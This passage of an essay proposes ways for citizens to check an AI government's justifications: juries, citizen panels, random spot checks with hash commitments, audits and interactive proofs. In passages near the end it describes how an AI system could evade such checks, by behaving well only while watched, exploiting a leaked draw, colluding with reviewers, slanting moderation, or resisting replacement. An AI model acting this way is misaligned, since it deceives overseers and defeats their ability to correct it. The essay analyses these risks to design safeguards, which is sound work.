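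Repeated trials are a more definite problem. Suppose a jury wrongly prefers a false justification 30% of the time. A developer who would gain €5 million from a wall in Denmouth could pay €75,000 for five trials and have an 83% chance of winning at least one. Carrow could challenge the verdict, but winning would be worth little once the builders had started work. Hanson suggests starting with a small jury and changing the justification only if the challenge then succeeds with a larger one.

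Larger juries help only if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If jurors judge independently and the majority decides, the chance of a correct verdict is:

| Each juror's chance of being right | Jury of 11 | Jury of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |

If a persuasive false argument reduced each juror's chance of being right from 60% to 45%, the larger jury would be much more likely to be wrong than the smaller one.

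Requiring more than a bare majority is another safeguard. In *Governance By Jury*, a related scheme of Hanson's, a challenger pays a fee, a government agency defends the existing policy, and the proposal passes if a set number of jurors support it. If 9 of 11 jurors were required, a false challenge that appeals to 55% of people would succeed 7% of the time, compared with 63% under majority rule. But a sound challenge that appeals to 60% would succeed only 12% of the time, compared with 75%.

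A high threshold therefore protects whatever is already in place. If critics needed nine votes to overturn a rationale, most bad rationales would survive. For a decision that is hard to reverse, the law could instead require the AI government to win nine votes before it acts. A rationale that convinced 90% of people would usually pass, and one that convinced 60% would usually fail, even if both were sound. Blocking some sound decisions is reasonable when waiting another year would do little harm, but not when a flood is likely this winter.

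### What voters learn from a panel

The best evidence that a small panel can inform a whole electorate comes from the Citizens' Initiative Review, which Oregon has adopted into law. Before a referendum, 20 to 24 randomly selected voters spend four or five days questioning campaigners and experts. They then write a single page with the main facts and the strongest accurate arguments on each side. The state includes this page in the official pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

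*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 such panels in five American states. The experiments gave some voters the panel's page and others the official guide or no information, then asked them all whether certain claims were true. In total, 10,872 voters assessed 82 claims. The study reports 44% correct answers without the page and about 60% with it, but elsewhere gives the gain as about 10 percentage points. Voters who read only the panel's page were right 50% of the time, compared with 44% for those who read only the official guide. Democrats and Republicans learned about the same amount.

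The page did not always improve answers. The first panel, on prison sentences, produced no improvement. Of the 69 claims with enough responses to analyse, the page improved answers on 33, made no clear difference on 33 and made answers worse on three, though the three declines could be due to chance.

The results suggest that a panel could turn an AI government's long rationale into a page that helps other citizens understand it, but they don't show that the panel would notice a false claim in it. The Oregon panels could consult experts from public agencies, universities and voluntary organisations. If all of those experts had used the same faulty AI model of the river, the panel's page would spread the mistake to the citizens who read it.

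### When voters reject what a panel recommends

An assembly can agree almost unanimously and still fail to win enough public support. In 2004, British Columbia asked 160 randomly chosen citizens to spend most of a year studying voting systems. They recommended a new system by 146 votes to 7. About 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, short of the 60% the province required. Support fell to 39% in a second referendum in 2009. An assembly in Ontario also recommended a new system by a huge majority, but only 37% of voters supported it in 2007.

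The comment on Hanson's post quotes Achen and Bartels, who describe the assemblies' recommendations as "decisively rejected". That is fair for Ontario and for British Columbia's second vote, but a clear majority of voters agreed with the assembly in British Columbia's first vote.

These defeats show that the public may reject a justification that a well-informed panel has accepted, so an AI government would often be mistaken if it treated a panel's approval as the consent of the whole population. The defeats do not prove that the assemblies were wrong, because most voters had not spent a year studying the question.

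### Should other citizens defer to a panel?

Most people will never sit on the panel that judges a particular decision, so they need a reason to accept its verdict. Mark Warren and John Gastil argued in 2015 that citizens can reasonably use such a panel as a trusted proxy because its members resemble the public, have no political career to protect, and have had time to study the evidence. Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, had argued that voters who know little about an issue would do better to follow more knowledgeable people like themselves than to follow a party.

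The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that deferring to a panel is as blind as deferring to experts. The members may resemble other citizens at first, but the evidence and discussion change their views. A citizen who did not take part can't tell whether she would have ended up in the majority or the minority, and she has no control over the panel. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (2025), Slater notes Lafont's related concern that government by lottery is rule by a minority, even if that minority is representative.

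Suppose an assembly of 100 accepts the flood rationale by 70 votes to 30. A resident of Carrow who cares a lot about promises has little reason to think she would have joined the 70. She would learn more if the assembly published a breakdown of the vote by members' initial views. If 20 members started with views like hers and 12 of them accepted the rationale, she would have some evidence that better information might change her mind. The evidence would be weak, because with only 20 people, the true share of people with her views who would accept the rationale could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

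The Oregon panels partly avoid Lafont's objection because they give voters facts and arguments and leave the decision to them. Gastil and colleagues found that people with more faith in public deliberation learned only modestly more from the page, so readers did not need to trust the panel very much to learn from it.

Slater adds that people may want to authorise a decision even if someone else would make the same choice for them. For example, an employer could reasonably object if an assistant ordered new furniture without asking, even if the employer would have ordered it anyway. Slater thinks a community can authorise an AI system's decision, perhaps by voting on it, but only if someone can explain the decision to its members.

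Warren and Gastil have the stronger case on factual questions that most people have no time to study, because their realistic alternatives are to defer to someone else or guess. Lafont has the stronger case on values. A panel can report which weighting most informed people prefer, but a citizen who disagrees is not mistaken. A government could respect both points by holding a public vote on the most important weightings, such as how far it may break its predecessors' promises, and asking juries only whether a particular rationale applies them properly.

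### Who chooses what the panel hears

Selecting citizens by lottery is an unusual way to address the regress of trust, in which each verifier needs another to check it. The final verifiers are people who held no office before the case and will hold none after it, so they have no position to protect, and anyone might be chosen for the next case. The draw is also easy to verify if officials use a public source of randomness, which random spot checks would need too.

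Few people who receive an invitation end up on the panel. Snohomish sent about 15,000 letters to find its members, and people who volunteer for three weekends of discussion may differ from those who don't. Organisers can correct for age and education, but interest and trust are harder. The British organisers tried by matching jurors' views on automation to those in a national survey of 2,074 adults. Panels can also shrink. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, 40 residents began the work, while KNKX counted 29 members.

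The organisers of a panel have more influence than its members may realise. In Snohomish, some members wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, and one complained that the facilitators kept steering them back to the agenda. The facilitators replied that they had to focus on what the county controls. The final report included the environmental proposals that members wrote in their own time, but only as an appendix. In the flood case, a facilitator could do more damage by ruling that construction costs were outside the jury's remit. The jurors would then never learn that €40 million would pay for only half a wall in Denmouth.

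An assembly can also lack relevant witnesses. The Snohomish assembly heard from professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from the county employees who use AI. The county's executive said it had kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members questioned this, and a councillor who had supported the project said it would have been better to include the employees. An AI government could give the same reason for withholding the engineers who maintain it, so a jury would need the power to summon them.

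Citizen panels also need reliable funding. Oregon's reviews have relied on private money, and the Scholars Strategy Network describes a proposal to pay for similar reviews in Massachusetts from the state budget. If an AI government controlled the budget, it could cut funding for any panel that might embarrass it, so the law would have to guarantee that funding. The Network also reports that people in Massachusetts focus groups wanted more details of how the process worked before they trusted its findings.

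In the British juries, a three-person oversight panel checked the briefings and presentations for bias. This adds another verifier, and it did not prevent the difference in witnesses between the health scenarios and the others. Giving the government and its critics equal numbers of witnesses would probably help more, because each side would have a motive to expose what the other left out. Jurors could also call their own witnesses.

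A jury that breaks up after one case has no track record, but the inspectorate could build one for the procedure by running mock juries on rationales with planted errors and measuring how often the juries accept the flawed rationales. It could also use the mock juries to compare facilitators and briefings. At the British rate of £525 per juror, including expenses, 40 mock juries of 18 would cost £378,000 in payments to jurors, which is affordable for decisions as large as the flood wall.

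The Snohomish members saw a need for checks beyond their own. One of their recommendations was a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify AI systems by risk and decide how to audit them. This division of labour may be sensible, but it would again require citizens to trust a standing body.

### Bribery

A large panel that exists for only a few weeks is difficult to bribe. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has used this point to argue for replacing elected legislatures with groups of about 300 people chosen by lottery, with each group responsible for a single area such as agriculture. In Slater's account of the argument, a politician with a long career can be a good investment for a wealthy interest group, while a member of a lottery-chosen group has little influence and serves for only three years.

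Slater also describes Lachlan Umbers's reply that interest groups would instead pay the experts who advise the members. The groups could fund research whose results suit them, and inexperienced members might be less likely to notice. It would be even easier for an AI government to influence members this way if it supplied the data, the models and the technical witnesses.

A standing assembly would gain experience but lose some of its protection against influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent one for the United Kingdom. Even if its members changed regularly, the staff who write the briefings would probably stay, which would make them worth influencing.

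Secret voting protects members from pressure, which matters when the government decides their taxes and benefits. The Snohomish members voted anonymously on their phones. A panel judging an AI government should probably use paper ballots, because the government might be able to see or alter electronic votes.

### Persuasion by AI

An AI system could influence the members by persuading them instead of bribing them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

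AI moved people's opinions about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points further, the best performers in a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. Practising against the same AI did not clearly improve the debaters' results. Among participants who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for a charity.

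*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This supports the objection to Hanson's court, which would pay authors for convincing juries, because the most successful author might be an AI system trained to convince them.

None of these experiments tested a jury. Each participant heard from one unopposed persuader, whereas jurors would hear both sides, discuss the case and have days to think. Debates between AI systems have helped human judges, although the judges' verdicts remained unreliable. A good briefing might not help jurors much, because knowledge of the subject gave people only limited protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

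Limiting how much an AI system can write is more promising. In the debaters' experiment, AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A jury could impose the same limits on AI witnesses, but they would still be as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. A limit of about 50 words could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

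Moderator is the most worrying role for an AI system, because every member hears from it and nobody is there to oppose it. AI can already do parts of this job. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes an assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, that used AI to record and analyse its discussions. It also describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which found common ground in divided groups more effectively than human mediators did. McKinney's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens’ Assemblies* lists eleven ways to use AI in an assembly.

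Such tools could let many more people take part, but an AI moderator can change a verdict without saying anything false, for example by leaving a juror's comment about the old weir out of its summary. Landemore warns in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that AI systems that summarise public opinion are not neutral. She cites a comparison of 25 leading models with a survey of people in 88 countries, which found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average person and reduced the diversity of moral views. Five small groups using the same model could therefore weigh homes against promises in the same way because their summaries shared the same bias.

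Recordings would let people compare a summary with what the members said. In Deschutes County, the organisers could share excerpts with the public if members agreed. An inspectorate could also divide a panel into separate groups, give each a different moderator, and compare the groups' votes. With two groups of 50, approval of 70% in one and 40% in the other would be strong evidence that the difference was not due to chance. A gap of 10 points would not be, so this test would catch only a moderator who had a large effect on the vote. It would also fail if the moderators were AI systems that shared a bias, so at least one group should have a human moderator and no AI tools.

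Jurors could still consult AI systems at home. Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and a juror who wanted to understand flood risk might well ask it or a similar system. Courts already tell jurors not to do their own research, but can't watch them every evening. If most jurors consulted the same model, they could all pick up the same mistake while each believed they had checked the evidence independently.

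## Random spot checks of decisions and of reasoning steps

Audits, debates and juries all take too long to use on each of 200,000 benefit claims a year. With random spot checks, reviewers would examine only a few claims, but thoroughly. The government would not know in advance which claims they would choose, so it would have to prepare every file as if it might be reviewed. Because the sample would be random, the reviewers could also draw conclusions about the files they hadn't read.

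### Commit first, then draw

A round of checks might work like this:

1. The government finishes its decisions for the month, numbers the files and deposits a copy of each with a court. It also publishes a *hash* of every file, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the contents.
2. After the deadline, a public draw selects some of the numbers.
3. Reviewers, such as those of an expert audit body, examine the selected files in depth.
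4. They publish how many files they read, what they found and how they reached each verdict.

The files have to be hashed before the draw because a government that knew the result could polish the selected files and neglect the others. An AI government could rewrite 300 rationales in minutes, while a human ministry might need weeks. Changing even one comma in a file changes its hash, so the hashes reveal any later tampering. They also let the public confirm, without seeing claimants' medical details, that the reviewers received the original files. A government much better at mathematics than its citizens might find a way to forge a hash, which is a reason to keep the court's copies too.

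The list must also be complete, because a random draw can't select a missing file. Each claimant could receive a receipt with a file number and hash, and check that both appear on the published list. People whose claims the government refused would have a reason to check, but those who wrongly received a benefit would not.

Citizens also need to know that nobody rigged the draw. Suppose the government, the opposition and a court each seal a digit in an envelope, and the digits are 7, 5 and 4. They add up to 16, and the result is the last digit, 6. If even one of the three chose at random, the result is random, whatever the other two wrote. Repeating this 20 times produces a 20-digit number called a seed, which a published program turns into a list of file numbers. The same seed always gives the same list, so anyone with a computer can confirm that the reviewers opened the right files. Election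 officials in Colorado produce a seed for their audits by rolling ten-sided dice at a public meeting.

### How many files to read

Let *p* be the share of files that are bad, *d* the chance that a reviewer who reads a bad file notices the problem, and *n* the number of files reviewed. Each review exposes a bad file with probability *pd*, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

| Among 200,000 benefit files | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad file |
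|---|---|
| 1% are bad and reviewers miss none | 299 |
| 1% are bad and reviewers miss half | 598 |
| 20 are bad in all and reviewers miss none | About 27,800 |

The formula treats every draw as independent and would give nearly 30,000 for the last row. The true figure is slightly lower because reviewers don't read the same file twice, which makes a difference once they read a seventh of all the files.

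The total number of files hardly affects how well a spot check works when the sample is a small part of the total. A sample of 299 would work as well for 20 million claims as for 200,000, so spot checks especially suit a government that makes a great many similar decisions.

If reviewers find all 299 sampled files sound, and have missed nothing, citizens can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all files are bad. But almost 2,000 people could still have received a wrong decision, and the sample would not identify any of them.

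Reviewers can also reject good files by mistake. If they wrongly reject 2% of good files, a sample of 299 files with 1% bad files would produce about three correct rejections and six false alarms. A second team should therefore examine each rejected file before anyone announces a failure.

Even a good system can be expected to produce some bad files. Suppose parliament tolerates an error rate of 1% and the government's actual rate is 0.1%. A sample of 299 files would contain at least one bad file about 26% of the time, so failing the government over a single bad file would be harsh. The inspectorate could instead decide beforehand to read 473 files and allow one bad file. This gives the same protection against a 1% error rate, and a government with a 0.1% rate would fail only about 8% of the time.

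### Elections as a model

Election officials already use sampling with a stated limit on its error. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they compare randomly drawn paper ballots with the machine count. Colorado has done this statewide since 2017. If the machine count gave the wrong winner, an audit with a fixed risk limit of, for example, 5% has at most a 5% chance of confirming the mistake.

Suppose the machines counted 100,000 ballots and gave one candidate 55% and the other 45%. If the result is wrong, the machines must have misread at least 5,000 ballots, or 5% of them. With that many errors, 59 randomly drawn ballots would all match the machines' records less than 5% of the time, so 59 matches are enough to confirm the winner. If the lead were only one percentage point, misreading 0.5% of the ballots could have changed the result, and officials would need 598 matches. When too many ballots fail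 to match, officials draw more, and if doubt remains they count every ballot by hand.

The same reasoning can make a fact in a one-off decision easy to check. The AI government's case for moving €40 million from Carrow to Denmouth relies on a list of 6,200 homes on Denmouth's flood plain. If the yearly flood risk there is 2%, Denmouth keeps its advantage over Carrow as long as it has more than 1,450 homes on the plain. The decision would change only if at least 4,750 of the listed addresses were false. In that case, an inspector who visited three addresses drawn at random from the list would have only about a 1% chance of finding a home at all three.

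The flood risk itself is harder to check. Election audits rely on paper ballots that voters marked or checked themselves and that the counting machines cannot alter. The 2% figure has no comparable independent record, and randomly sampling the river model's output would only test whether that output is internally consistent.

### Rare and grave decisions

Uniform sampling selects files without regard to their importance. If one of the government's 40 flood-defence decisions is badly wrong and reviewers examine four at random, they have a 10% chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% would mean examining 38, which is barely less work than examining all 40.

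*Weighted sampling* gives serious decisions a higher chance of selection. Suppose 2,000 of the 200,000 benefit decisions take away a person's entire income, 20 of these are bad, and reviewers can read 1,000 files. If every file had an equal chance of selection, they would read about ten of the serious ones and have roughly a 10% chance of finding a bad decision, even if they recognized every one they read. If they spent half their reviews on the serious files, the chance would be more than 99%. This would weaken the check on ordinary decisions only slightly, because 500 ordinary files would still have a 99% chance of including at least one error if 1% of those decisions were wrong.

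The sample includes a larger share of the serious files than of the ordinary ones, so to estimate the overall error rate, the reviewers would have to count each serious file as four files and each ordinary file as 396.

But a government that knows the weights also knows which decisions reviewers rarely check. It could handle ordinary claims less scrupulously, or describe a serious decision as an ordinary one. The weights should therefore depend on something it can't relabel, such as the amount of money a claimant loses, and every file should have some chance of selection. Even weighted spot checks don't suit a decision that is the only one of its kind, such as the flood wall, which should always be reviewed.

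### Whether the threat of review deters

Spot checks may also prevent bad decisions that reviewers would never have found. Someone who cares only about the expected result will not cheat if

chance of review × chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

Suppose the government could save €8,000 by wrongly refusing a claim. If reviewers read a random 299 of 200,000 files and recognize half of the wrongful refusals they read, they have about a 1 in 1,340 chance of catching that one. The penalty would have to be about €10.7 million to cancel out the saving on average. Reading 10% of the files would reduce the required penalty to €160,000, but would take 20,000 reviews.

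A small sample deters a policy of wrongful refusals more effectively than a single one, provided the penalty applies to the policy as a whole. Refusing 2,000 valid claims would save €16 million, and the same 299 reviews would have a 78% chance of exposing at least one of those refusals. A penalty of about €20.6 million for the whole policy would therefore be enough to offset the savings.

From 2003 to 2015, Brazil's federal audit office chose municipalities by public lottery and examined how they had spent federal money. In 2008 Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities with similar levels of reported corruption, some audited before the 2004 municipal elections and others after. Publishing the findings before the vote hurt corrupt mayors' chances of re-election, especially where a local radio station could spread the news.

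Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) later studied the effects of past audits in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so the lottery sometimes chose the same place again. Avis and colleagues could therefore compare municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time, and only chance determined which group a municipality was in. A past audit reduced corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. Using a model fitted to the data, they attribute most of the fall in corruption to politicians' greater fear of consequences other than losing an election.

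An 8% reduction is modest, but it probably understates the lottery's full effect. Municipalities without a past audit also knew they might be selected, and the comparison leaves out any corruption that this risk prevented in both groups. However, the effect did not reach everyone. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied officials below the politicians and found a short-run improvement only in managerial practices, which lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities.

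An AI system does not stand for election and cannot be sent to prison. If the state paid the system's fines, the money would come from taxpayers, so it makes more sense to fine the company that supplied the system. For example, Utah lets Nolla Health use AI to prescribe acne treatments. The company's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the AI's outputs. This gives the company a reason to build a safer system, though it does not deter the system itself.

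Developers could also train the system on the reviewers' findings to make similar mistakes less likely. This would correct mistakes more than deter them, and the system might learn to avoid only the ones that reviewers notice. Threatening to take decisions away from the system would deter it only if it wanted to keep making them, and it would then also have a reason to resist being replaced.

### Utah's move from full review to sampling

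Utah's arrangement with Nolla began in October 2026 and shows how a regulator might move from checking everything to checking a sample. The AI system asks patients questions, scans their faces and chooses from a list of approved treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's account of three stages:

| Stage | What physicians review |
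|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says that the last sample is weekly and that the pilot will end on 5 October 2027. The company can move to the next stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious harm to patients, and gets the state's written approval.

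These targets are reasonable for acne creams, but meeting them would reveal little about rare, serious harms. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, it would still have about a 61% chance of treating 500 patients without harming any. A 10% sample would include only one in ten of the dangerous prescriptions. The rule about side effects helps because reviewers then check the cases where something has visibly gone wrong. A benefits office could similarly review every appeal, but it would still need a random sample to find benefits paid by mistake.

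The choice of reviewers is a weakness. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors were far more truthful when the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. Utah's contract does provide for sending data to outside auditors whom the state has vetted, and they could correct for a lenient team if they also reread some of the cases.

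An earlier pilot in the state suggests that the move to sampling can be slow. Doctronic, another company, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before random sampling of about 10% begins. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the pilot still in its first phase after five months of results had been released. Doctronic's own physicians produced those results, and the state has since begun an independent review. The state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious safety incidents but notes that outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately try to mislead the system.

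### Random checks inside one argument

A random draw can also select steps within a single justification. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when such checks would give a person good grounds for accepting an argument they could not have produced. They borrow from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In their version, the prover is an AI system and the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

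Their running example is an AI system that has drawn up a conference timetable and claims it has no clashes.

1. The organiser fixes the timetable and the records of who is available when, then lists every requirement the timetable has to meet. Doing this first prevents the AI's answers from influencing what gets checked.
2. The organiser draws one requirement at random, for instance that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. The AI has to point to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the records.
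3. A failed check ends the review and the organiser rejects the claim. A passed check adds evidence, and it adds more if the check was likely to expose a false claim.
4. The organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a level fixed in advance. If the organiser runs out of time before then, the claim fails.

Suppose the person carries out each check correctly with probability *c*, a correct check exposes a false claim with probability at least *s*, and an honest AI system gives an adequate answer with probability *a*. If these numbers stay the same throughout, the two guarantees after *n* checks are:

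chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − *cs*)ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*ac*)ⁿ

The limit on false acceptance holds no matter how cleverly the AI system lies, even if it adapts its answers to earlier questions. The limit has the same form as the calculation for benefit files, in which the chance of missing every error shrinks with each draw.

Both expressions get smaller as *n* grows, so extra checks make false acceptance less likely and false rejection more likely. A true claim has to pass every check, and each check gives the AI another chance to answer badly and the person another chance to misread the answer. In one numerical example, a correct check exposes a false claim 80% of the time, the AI always answers adequately, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check.

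| Checks | False acceptance, at most | False rejection, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% |
| 11 | Almost zero | 19.9% |
| 12 | Almost zero | 22.0% |

If citizens wanted to keep false acceptance below 10% and false rejection below 20%, the review could have anywhere from two to eleven checks.

Most official arguments would be harder to check this way. A timetable of ten sessions has 100 requirements, and a single clash may violate only one of them, so a random check might expose it 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who is right 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. The same person would almost certainly make at least one mistake in 332 checks, so the method cannot give useful assurance that a true claim would pass. If only one question in five came from the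 random draw and the rest followed up suspicious answers, the number of checks needed would rise to 1,663.

Even a person who made one mistake in 1,000 checks would need 299 passes, and a true claim would be guaranteed only about a 74% chance of surviving them all. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker and more reliable.

Sampling works much better when a false claim can be detected in many places. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a known shortcut for checking whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. Each random check exposes a wrong answer at least half the time, wherever the mistake is. Under their assumptions about human reliability, five checks accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. If a person redid the whole multiplication instead, the limit on wrongly accepted answers would be 6.2%,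 because people are more likely to make mistakes in a long calculation.

Some flood forecasts would fall between these cases, such as the one in which an AI critic could not locate the 20 bad estimates among 10,000. Reviewers who read about 1,390 of those estimates at random would have a 95% chance of finding a bad one, provided they could recognise it. But if the argument for Denmouth depended on a single faulty inference among 5,000 steps, they would have to read 4,750 steps for the same chance.

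The guarantees also require a claim with a definite true or false answer, so they don't cover the weighing of values.

The experiments that accompany this theory involved only AI models. One model defended an answer and another questioned it, without random draws or an evidence threshold. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of a stronger model's wrong initial answers and 67% of its right ones unchanged. On a harder set, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval no longer indicated that an answer was right. When the researchers told the stronger model to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6% to 9% of the time.

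The simulations therefore don't show how reliably people would carry out the checks, and both guarantees depend on this. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and combining their judgments did not produce a reliable verdict.

### A smaller problem of trust

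Random selection reduces the number of judgments that have to be trustworthy from 200,000 to a few hundred, though citizens still have to trust someone to decide whether each selected file is sound. With so few files to check, they could use reviewers they trust more. For example, two teams that distrust each other could read every selected file, and a judge could hear their disagreements in public.

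Sampling can also be used to check the reviewers' work. Suppose a team reviews 299 files but does a tenth of them carelessly. If a second team repeats the work on 30 files drawn at random, it has a 96% chance of picking at least one of the careless reviews. Juries could recheck the 30 files, which would take only 540 people at 18 jurors a file, though files that depend on a statistical forecast would still need experts.

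Brazil used a simpler way to protect its auditors from local influence. Ferrali and Kim report that the government recruits auditors on merit and sends them to each municipality for only two weeks, which leaves officials there little time to win them over. They also note that earlier studies found no evidence of manipulated reports. Short visits would protect auditors of an AI government less, because they could not get out of its reach as easily.

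### When the government can see the check coming

If the government knew in advance which 299 files would be drawn, it could handle those perfectly and do as it liked with the other 199,701, and the reviewers would still report an excellent result. A larger sample would not help if the government knew that one too. Several parties should therefore contribute to the random seed, and no contribution should be on a computer the government can read until the files are final.

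An AI system could also cheat without knowing which cases will be drawn, by recognising when somebody is watching. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. An AI system could similarly behave well during a trial period in which physicians or officials review every case, then change once sampling begins. Drawing from finished files avoids this problem, because when the system makes a decision, nothing distinguishes the files reviewers will read from the ones they won't. Rerunning a stored copy of the system is less safe, since the copy might recognise the rerun as a test. Reviewers should therefore compare the copy's answers with the government's original decisions.

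The government could collude with reviewers after the draw. Once the selected file numbers are public, it knows which few hundred files will be reviewed and can concentrate its persuasion or bribes on their reviewers. The inspectorate could assign reviewers to files by a second draw and keep the assignments secret until the reviewers have submitted their reports.

If AI reviewers overlook the same kind of mistake as the government's system, *d* is zero for that kind, and the formula gives a zero chance of finding it however many files they read. An average detection rate can hide this, because reviewers who catch half of all planted errors may be catching every error of one kind and none of another. Reading 598 files instead of 299 would then only turn up more of the kind they already catch. Part of each sample should therefore go to people working without AI tools, who could at least find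 mistakes that the AI systems all miss but that are simple enough for a person to see.

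## Combining the arrangements and deciding what follows a failed check

No single arrangement can check every part of a justification, and each has a weak point that a colluding government could use.

| Arrangement | What it can check | Where its regress stops | Collusion that defeats it | Time and skilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit bodies | Facts, calculations, legal authority, past forecasts | Measurements that a second team can repeat | Auditors go easy on a government that supplies their money, access or tools | Months; many specialists |
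| AI critics | Any flaw that a critic can point to and a judge can confirm | The judge's verdict | The critic attacks a sound step and omits the bad one | Minutes to days; few specialists, but a competent judge |
| Citizen assemblies and juries | The weighing of values; whether the evidence is strong enough | Citizens who hold no office before or after the case | Staff, witnesses or an AI moderator slant what the panel hears | Weeks; about 20 citizens for each jury, with experts as witnesses |
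| Random spot checks | Whatever the reviewers can judge, and error rates across many decisions | A public draw, then a small group of reviewers | Someone leaks the draw, or wins over the reviewers after it | Hours for each file; specialists for a few hundred files |

The arrangements also depend on one another. A critic can allege that a river gauge is in the wrong place, but someone has to go and check. A jury can decide how much doubt is tolerable only after someone has estimated how much there is. A spot check is a way of choosing cases, which auditors, critics or jurors must then judge.

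Human time is likely to be scarcer than AI time. In the writing system that Waites describes, a short document cost $0.29 on average, including AI review. At that price, an AI critic could read all 200,000 benefit files for $58,000 a year, and even at ten times the price the total would be $580,000. It makes sense to run critics on everything and have people review the points that remain in dispute, plus a random sample of the rest.

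### One procedure for the flood decision

Suppose the AI government wants to move the €40 million from Carrow to Denmouth. A combined procedure might take twelve weeks, with a further check two years later.

1. Before comparing the towns, the government deposits its criteria with a court. It then files its rationale, its evidence and the list of towns it rejected. The money stays where it is.
2. In weeks 1 and 2, three critics from different developers examine the file, and Carrow enters a fourth. They accept the arithmetic and the legal power to move the money. They dispute the number of homes, the cost of the wall and the 2% flood risk.
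3. In weeks 3 to 8, auditors visit randomly chosen addresses and confirm the 6,200 homes. Builders' estimates show that €40 million would finish the wall. Using only water levels recorded since engineers removed the weir, the auditors put the yearly flood risk between 0.3% and 0.8%, and report that they cannot narrow the range.
4. In weeks 9 to 12, a jury of 24 votes on two questions. Has the government shown that a wall in Denmouth would protect more homes? If so, is the gain large enough to justify breaking the promise to Carrow, under the weighting that parliament has set?
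5. Two years later, a public draw reopens four of the government's 40 flood decisions. Reviewers who took no part in them look again, with two more years of river data. The draw also picks some of the auditors' measurements and some points the critics conceded, and other people repeat that work.

The auditors' range leaves the jury with a choice, because new defences would spare about 19 to about 50 homes a year in Denmouth, against 29 in Carrow. If the law requires 16 votes and only seven jurors answer yes to the first question, the rationale fails and Carrow keeps the money. The jury has then found only that the government did not prove its case for Denmouth, not that Carrow is the better site.

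Verifiers may be wrong to refuse a rationale, so the draw of decisions to reopen should include those whose rationales they refused as well as those they passed. If it included only approved decisions, verifiers would learn about their false acceptances but not their false rejections, and would probably become stricter every year.

With two votes, the government also learns what it has to fix. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) recommends something similar for AI systems that prepare official decisions, with a mandatory critique of each output and a written ruling on the critique. Disagreement is then recorded routinely, without anyone needing the courage to raise it.

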